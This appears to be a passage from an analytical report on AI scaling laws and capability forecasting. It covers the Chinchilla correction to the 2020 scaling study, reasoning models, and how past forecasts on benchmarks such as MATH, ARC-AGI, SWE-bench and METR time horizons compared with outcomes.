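Pearce and Song traced much of the error to how the 2020 study counted parameters. A language model contains a table, called the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding's parameters out of their count because this gave cleaner curves. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the embedding can make up most of a small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, it makes up 83% of a model with one million other parameters, half of a model with ten million,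 and less than 5% of a model with one billion.

Leaving out the embedding parameters distorts the exponent. Suppose model size and data should grow equally, and a developer increases both the total number of parameters and the data by a factor of 3.5. In a very small model, the parameters outside the embedding can then grow from one million to ten million. Counting only those parameters gives a tenfold increase in size and a 35-fold increase in compute, and so an exponent of about 0.65 instead of 0.5. Pearce and Song's full simulation, which also recalculated the best model size under the narrower definition of compute, gave 0.74 to 0.78, close to the published 0.73.

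In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues used more than 900 training runs to reproduce the mistake and then remove its causes one at a time. They started from the exponent of 0.88 that the 2020 study had found before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step). The table gives their results on two collections of web text.

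| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None (reproduction of the 2020 study) | 0.84–0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.70–0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50–0.52 |

The warmup is an opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually. The 2020 study used the same warmup for every model, and it was so long that some small models reached their ideal amount of training before it ended. These models needed extra text to get past the warmup, so small models seemed to need more data than they did. As a result, data needs seemed to grow slowly with model size, and it seemed best to use most of any new compute for larger models.

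In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the faulty law fit the data about as well as the corrected one, accounting for at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. Pearce and Song showed that with the embedding left out, the true relation is not a power law, although it looks like one over a limited range of small models. A close fit within the tested range therefore could not show that the curve would bend beyond it.

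The mistake also affected a forecast of where scaling would end. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that data would eventually grow too slowly under their rule to support the loss they predicted. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. By Forethought's figures, GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute. The predicted limit depended on the slow growth of data under Kaplan's rule, which developers had changed by then.

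The correction has held up reasonably well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main results survived sizable changes. But the rule of thumb drawn from it, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now often train small models on far more text than this because small models are cheaper to run. The rule therefore no longer predicts what they will build, even if the formula behind it is correct.

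### Reasoning models

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users had already found that asking an ordinary model to think step by step could help, but those gains soon ran out as the chains got longer, according to an Epoch AI article from when reasoning models were new.

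OpenAI did not publish its training method in detail, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method starts with a pretrained model and problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and reinforcement learning makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the scores for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first version, depended only on whether the answer was correct and the response followed the required format. Nobody scored the steps in between, yet the model learned to write long chains of reasoning that improved its answers.

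R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the final model on thousands of readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers.

This method gave developers two more inputs to scale. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of problems and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. The gains varied by task. On MMLU, o1 scored 90.8% against 88.0% for GPT-4o, and human raters did not prefer an early version of o1 for some writing tasks. Forethought points out that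 the compute axes on OpenAI's charts are logarithmic, so each equal step in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again.

Pretraining loss has become a much weaker guide to capability as a result. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, published figures on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149), so ranking the two by pretraining loss would put them in the wrong order.

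Training compute has also become less informative. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). More efficient algorithms could explain part of this, so it can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

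### Are these real breaks, or labels applied afterwards?

The break in training compute around 2010 is a real slope change, although its exact date is unclear. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 17 to 29 months before the break and 4 to 9 months after it, and these ranges do not overlap. They saw no sudden jump at the start of deep learning, and their growth rates barely change if the era begins in 2012 instead.

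The third era rests on weaker evidence. Sevilla and colleagues chose the large models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold. The group contained fewer than 20 models, so its slower growth might be noise. Among models that set a new record for training compute, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that other interpretations were possible.

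Such choices can greatly change a forecast. Sevilla and colleagues cite one earlier analysis that found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, and another that found more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Over four years, the first rate gives about 18,000-fold growth and the second less than fourfold. Both analyses used small samples and assumed a single trend. The second compared GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go system that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time.

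The Chinchilla correction in 2022 gave researchers a better estimate of the relation between size, data and loss. The relation itself did not change, and neither did the way Transformers learn. In climate terms, the correction was closer to revising the response factor than to a change in the climate. But it affected extrapolations of the size of the largest models much as a real break would have, because developers changed what they built.

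People disagree most about reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that pretraining might be near its limits and that developers might put their next increases in compute into running models instead. Epoch AI's article responded that reasoning models are probably continuous with earlier innovations. Developers already had several ways to trade training compute for inference compute, and none had greatly shifted the balance between developing models and serving users. The article presented its view as a guess because there was little data yet on reasoning models.

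The history of the ideas supports Epoch AI's side. ARC Prize, which runs reasoning benchmarks, described o1 as applying the existing step-by-step approach during both training and use. AlphaGo had combined neural networks with reinforcement learning years earlier. But ideas that develop gradually can still break a trend. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss but very different abilities, so the old relation between pretraining loss and ability no longer held. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also found that capability growth accelerated at roughly the time reasoning models arrived.

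Developers have added these methods to pretraining without replacing it. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model already trained on a vast amount of text, and o1 also depended on pretraining data. Pretraining has also kept improving. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's private code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this loss in November 2026 as a shared measure of progress across companies.

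A scaling law for pretraining can stay accurate while becoming less useful for predicting what AI can do. Similarly, the formula for carbon dioxide forcing remains correct when aerosol pollution changes, but it no longer gives the whole change in temperature. Climate scientists can add the aerosol forcing because it is measured in the same unit, watts per square metre, whereas AI researchers have no agreed unit for adding the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute.

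## How did forecasts made before a change of method turn out?

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low when new methods followed. Extending the best-known trend in training compute, however, would have given estimates that were far too high. Some errors had other causes, and some forecasts made between changes of method did well.

### Competition mathematics and 10³⁵ parameters

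Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a benchmark of 12,500 high-school mathematics competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). They further trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on mathematics exercises and then tested them. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, solved 5.4% of the problems, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, solved 6.9%. A student who disliked mathematics solved 40% of a sample of 20 problems.

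Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size. A line through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models reproduces the figure:

1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a 15-fold increase, or 1.18 tenfold steps, and it added 1.5 points. Each tenfold step therefore adds about 1.28 points.
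2. Getting from 5.4% to 40% takes another 34.6 points, or about 27 tenfold steps.
3. Starting from 10⁸ parameters, 27 tenfold steps lead to 10³⁵.

That is more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3. The data covered little more than one tenfold increase in model size, and the line extended 26 tenfold increases beyond them. A least-squares fit to all four GPT-2 sizes gives about 10³⁶ parameters.

The paper had evidence that more than size mattered. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on the exercises scored about as well as a 13-billion-parameter model that wasn't. Writing out a solution before answering lowered the largest GPT-2 model's score from 6.9% to 5.3%, perhaps because early mistakes caused errors in later steps. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this might change once models wrote more reliably.

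It changed within 15 months. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained Google's general-purpose PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The resulting models, called Minerva, were given four worked solutions in the prompt and wrote out their steps. The largest PaLM model had scored 8.8%. Its Minerva version scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem, and 50.3% when the team took the most common answer from 64 attempts. A Minerva model with 62 billion parameters, about a third the size of GPT-3, scored 43.4% when the team took its most common answer.

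Larger size alone would still not have been enough. PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8%. With size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the first and last of these scores would reach 40% at more than 10¹⁹ parameters. Better prompting did help some general models, such as OpenAI's davinci-002, which reached 19.1% with the same four worked solutions.

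Reasoning models raised scores much further. In OpenAI's tests of September 2024, GPT-4o solved 60.3% of MATH problems and o1 solved 94.8%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 97.3%. The clearest comparison with 2021 comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the same size as the largest GPT-2, that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its large model. It scored 84.9% on MATH-500, while a mathematics model of that size without the reasoning training scored 51.7%. The problems have been public since 2021, so some models may have seen them in training, but that could hardly explain such a large rise.

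Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that bigger models would not reach 40% if the trend continued, and that the field would need better algorithms. This conditional statement was right. They did not forecast that 40% was out of reach, and anyone who read the statement as a forecast of slow progress was assuming that better algorithms would take a long time to arrive.

### What did paid forecasters expect?

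In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts for it and three other benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares them with the best results as of 30 June 2022. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, but Minerva scored 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the best result was about 68%. They were closer on the other two benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than predicted in recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower in recognising images that an attacker had subtly altered.

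Steinhardt was surprised at the time that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, a score that Minerva reached three years early. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, but this explains only part of the miss. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for an unrestricted forecast of MATH in 2026, and Minerva's 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

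This miss was less clear-cut than it looks, because Google published Minerva on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best published score was still 6.9%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When progress comes in jumps, whether a forecast turns out too low or too high can depend on the closing date.

The next round of forecasts was more accurate. Steinhardt made personal forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva's result was known, and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). GPT-4 with extra mathematics training had reached 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The MMLU result was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than Steinhardt. Steinhardt had also listed likely sources of improvement on MATH, and most of them came about, but the list omitted the larger amounts of text used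 to train new models.

Two good forecasts are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that extrapolation works better while developers keep improving a known approach. Hypermind's forecasters, however, missed badly on MMLU again. In a separate tournament, generalists with strong forecasting records initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, which GPT-4 passed in 2023.

*What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by 2025. The final crowd forecast of 95% was close to the answer of 94.8%, but it deserves less credit than its accuracy suggests, because o1's score of 94.8% had been public for more than three months when the question closed.

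### What would a 3.4-month doubling have cost?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. It had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

OpenAI thought the largest runs of the time used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy. Suppose that hardware cost $5 million and a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years. The cost of keeping up with the trend then grows about eightfold a year.

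| Year | Hardware for the largest run, if the trend had continued |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $5 million |
| 2020 | $330 million |
| 2022 | $22 billion |
| 2024 | $1.5 trillion |

OpenAI estimated the world's spending on computer hardware at $1 trillion a year. If the cost of a single training run had kept growing eightfold each year, it would have exceeded that amount after six years. A starting cost eight times higher or lower would move the date by only one year.

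The trend ended well before developers ran out of money. Based on OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3, published about two and a half years later, used about twice as many, but the trend implied roughly 500 times as many. By 2025 the largest known training run, Grok 4, had used about 3,300 times as many operations as AlphaGo Zero, while the trend implied more than 100 million times as many.

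AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, which makes the growth before it look faster and the growth after it look slower. Sevilla and colleagues' longer dataset also gives slower growth than OpenAI's line. OpenAI had fitted its line to only 15 systems, but it knew that the growth continued because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and companies kept paying for them. OpenAI warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but it gave no date and said it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term.

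Compute grew far more slowly than the 2018 trend, while abilities on MATH grew far faster than the 2021 line. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the slowdown in compute, and assumed that abilities would slow with it, would have badly underestimated abilities.

### Did scaling hit a wall in 2024?

In November 2024, TIME summarised reports that larger models were giving diminishing returns. Reuters and Bloomberg had described the problem at several leading companies, and The Information had reported that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model fell short of expectations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought the gains from bigger models had levelled off. Gary Marcus, who had been predicting since 2022 that progress would hit a wall, said "Now it seems like we are stuck." Anthropic reported no deviation from scaling laws, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that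 there was no wall. All four had a commercial or reputational interest in the answer.

The method that would make these reports outdated was already public, as OpenAI had published o1's results two months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. In programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reached the 96th percentile.

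The reports may still have been right about Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But o1's gains probably did not come from a larger pretraining run. TIME noted that OpenAI reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning" internally, which suggests that the underlying model was about GPT-4's size. It was a mistake to conclude from disappointing returns on larger pretraining runs that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

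Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave TIME two less dramatic explanations for the apparent lull. One was that people at the companies had held extremely high expectations. The other was that the industry was partly waiting for hardware. GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, and another increase of that size would need up to a million AI chips, more than any known cluster contained.

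Reasoning models then led some people to expect too much. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes the hope that training on reasoning problems would also make models good at working on their own for long periods. By January 2026 many people thought AI agents were becoming more autonomous, but 80,000 Hours attributed any such gain to training specifically on autonomous tasks. A new method can therefore raise progress above the old trend in some areas and barely change it in others.

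### ARC-AGI before and after reasoning models

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests from ARC Prize. In the first two, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. These are the scores that ARC Prize has published or verified:

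| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | September 2024 | o1-preview | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% (87.5% with far more inference compute) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
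| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models) |

A straight line through the ARC-AGI scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4o would have reached 75% in about 2080, but a model reached that score within months. Few people would have trusted a line through two points. A forecaster could more easily have gone wrong in September 2024, when the new method was known but looked weak on this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasted o1's modest ARC-AGI scores with its impressive ones on mathematics and programming contests. A forecaster who judged reasoning models by those ARC-AGI scores would have been wrong three months later.

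The very low starting scores on the second and third tests are weaker evidence of a break. ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so the first scores are low and leave a lot of room for a fast rise. The two results for GPT-6.2 Astra also show how much a score can depend on the setup. A forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score in November 2026" could have been 30 points off because of the setup alone.

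### Scoring a forecast for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, chose their method by testing it on the past. They compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores on 38 existing models, fitting each one to older models and checking it on newer ones. For their forecasts they used the method that came second, because it needed only public data. It has two steps:

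1. Fit a straight line that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models and pick the better one.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the benchmark score from the Elo rating.

In the tests on past models, this method was typically off by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the results were weak evidence of how the method would do over a year.

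The forecasts covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Two benchmarks each had a low forecast for a simple setup and a high one for the best published setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the predictions for January 2026 were 54% and 87%. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, they were 55% and 66%. RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, had one forecast of 0.73, on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert.

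SWE-bench Verified is the easiest of the three to check, because developers published results on it with most major releases. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the high forecast. The same model scored about 74%, about 20 points above the low forecast, on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent with only a command line.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. The forecast for the simple setup did prove too low, but the one for the best setup did not. A shrinking gap between the two setups may explain both results. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple tools and 62% with the best published ones. The forecasts assumed that a gap of this size would last, but by January 2026 it had shrunk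 to about seven points, probably because developers had trained into the models much of what elaborate setups used to supply.

### A forecast that aged in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the record was then about five hours, and the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours because growth might recently have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

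In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after the previous record holder. By 5 March, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

The 12-hour estimate is too uncertain to support that revision alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since January. Cotra relied more on results from individual tasks. METR's set contained 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a compiler, that would take one person weeks or months.

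Unlike in the other cases, no known change of method came between the forecast and the revision. Reasoning models had been around for more than a year. Cotra had the right data and knew that the trend might have steepened, but adjusted only slightly for this.

The same set of predictions included ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026. In August, Cotra scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecast. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which Cotra had given about an 80% chance. Games were a bit ahead. Video and organising events were roughly on track, and no AI was close to planning a wedding unaided. Overall, Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to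 specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

### Which way did the errors go, and why?

| Forecast or extrapolation | Error | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model size needed for 40% on MATH (2021) | Progress far too slow | Mathematics training, worked steps and voting |
| Hypermind on MATH (2021) | Too low by 38 points | The same, in one result on the closing day |
| Compute doubling every 3.4 months (2018) | Far too high | Cost, and an exceptional last data point |
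| A wall in AI progress (2024) | Too pessimistic | Reasoning training |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple setup (2025) | Too low by about 20 points | Models trained to work as agents |
| SWE-bench Verified, best setup (2025) | Too high by about 6 points | Elaborate setups added less than before |
| 24-hour time horizon (January 2026) | Probably too low | Growth faster than the long-run trend |

The arrival of reasoning models was the main factor only in the 2024 case and ARC-AGI. Minerva exceeded the MATH trend line two years before o1, with a Transformer, more suitable training text and a better way of using the model's answers. A forecaster who watched only for large, widely recognised changes of method would have missed this advance. The compute trend failed mostly for economic reasons.

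The forecasts that were much too low concerned mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress was slower than expected in recognising altered images, and about as expected in organising events. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would therefore correct some errors and create others.

These cases also cannot show how often AI forecasts fail, because people remember and retell dramatic misses, while a benchmark score that matches the forecast rarely gets an article. Selection can favour successes too. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* looks back at an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo that drew attention largely because so much of it came true.

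Surveys that ask everyone the same questions in advance avoid much of this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses one such survey. Cotra, who took part, made forecasts that were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Cotra expected the AI companies' combined annual revenue to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached about $30 billion.

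## Did capability trends bend when reasoning models arrived?

AI progress sped up in 2024 on three of the four measures Epoch AI has tested, at about the time the first reasoning models came out. Reasoning training probably explains much of the change, but models without it were also improving quickly by mid-2024. Nearly all the evidence comes from programming and mathematics.

To find a bend in a trend, researchers need a measure that covers several generations of models. Most benchmarks cover only a few years because models' scores soon rise from near zero to near the maximum. Researchers therefore rely mainly on two measures that cover longer periods, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

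### What do the ECI and the time horizon measure?

The ECI merges results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Like the time horizon, it uses item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. This is the branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each test item a difficulty, and looks for the values that best reproduce the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) states the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability:

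P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 50% of the time, and a model whose ability is three units higher succeeds 95% of the time.

Suppose an old model solves 50% of an easy benchmark and 5% of a hard one, while a newer model solves 95% and 50%. Both results put the newer model three units higher. If a later model solves 95% of the hard benchmark, it is another three units higher, even though the easy benchmark has almost no room left to show the gain.

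ECI points are arbitrary units with no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate. AI agents attempt every task several times, and a program scores the results.

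For each model, METR (2026) fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Its formula can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. With an illustrative β of 0.8, the formula gives these chances:

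| Time the task takes a person | Chance that GPT-5 completes it |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 24 minutes. A model with a "two-hour" horizon is therefore fairly reliable only on tasks shorter than half an hour.

Time horizons are measured in human working time, though people often misread them as the time an AI can work alone. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than of an experienced colleague's. The 50% chance of success is an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every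 time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several sets of competition and research mathematics problems, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets.

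| Curve | Formula | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump |
| Joined lines | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate, at any date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
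| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

Since a close fit to past data can't show which curve is right, Epoch AI scored the curves on data they had not yet seen:

1. Fit each curve to the early models only. For the ECI, this first set ended in June 2024.
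2. Predict the scores of later models and calculate the typical error over the next six months.
3. Add one more model to the first set and repeat until the data run out.

Epoch AI chose the six-month window in advance, as a compromise between forecasting meaningfully far ahead and having only a short record to work with. It prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only record-setting models or every main release from three companies. To test the rankings, it removed individual models or stretches of data and checked whether another curve ranked first.

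The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, but several of the accelerating curves performed nearly as well on each. In the split, the line for reasoning models started with a jump and then rose two to three times as steeply as the line for other models. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it is that progress settled at a new constant rate. Foster and Rahmstorf's analysis of recent warming left the same doubt about the shape of the curve.

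The test also favors the winning curve, which Epoch AI included in 2026, when the outcome was already known. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a separate line to reasoning models, because none had been released. The curve's success therefore does not show that anyone could have foreseen the bend.

### Why WeirdML matters

On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best, and Epoch AI found no sign of acceleration. If reasoning training had raised ability across the board, progress should have sped up there too, because WeirdML is also a programming test whose results a program can check.

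Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual setup explains this result. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If that is right, the acceleration depends on how closely a test resembles what developers train for, and it occurred on only some programming tests.

But the exception is weak evidence, because the WeirdML index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Suppose an index truly rises by 6 points a year, and individual scores scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 3 points. Five models spread evenly over one year will usually give a fitted slope between −1 and 13 points a year. With nine models over two years, the range narrows to between 3 and 9. A later slope of 14 would be well outside the second range but barely outside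 the first. WeirdML may therefore have had no break, or one that a year of earlier data was too little to detect.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI later estimated the two rates using ECI data from September 2026. It treated all models up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven it named, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It treated all later models as reasoning models. It then fitted one line to the 13 models that had set a record among reasoning models and another to the 10 that had set a record among non-reasoning models.

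The trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the line for other models rises by 6. When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, the lines were at 137.3 and 132.6. That jump of about 4.7 points would have taken almost nine months at the slower rate.

Extended to 12 November 2026, the two lines differ by about 22 points. The non-reasoning line reaches about 146. The reasoning line reaches 168.0, and Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record runs from 164.5 to 174.1. According to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

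A forecast from the old line would have been about 28 points too low, which is two years of progress even at the faster rate. The new record was also at the very top of the reasoning line's 90% interval. Growth may have steepened again, but a 90% interval is expected to miss one result in ten. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, fell from 154.0 in an earlier version to 153.1 in the later one.

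### From seven months to under four

METR's estimates of the time horizon's doubling time have fallen as new models have come out. The table's figures for earlier periods come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), and the latest comes from METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

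| Period or publication | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | 210 days (7 months) | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days (6 months) | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days (4.4 months) | 6.5-fold |
| METR's update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

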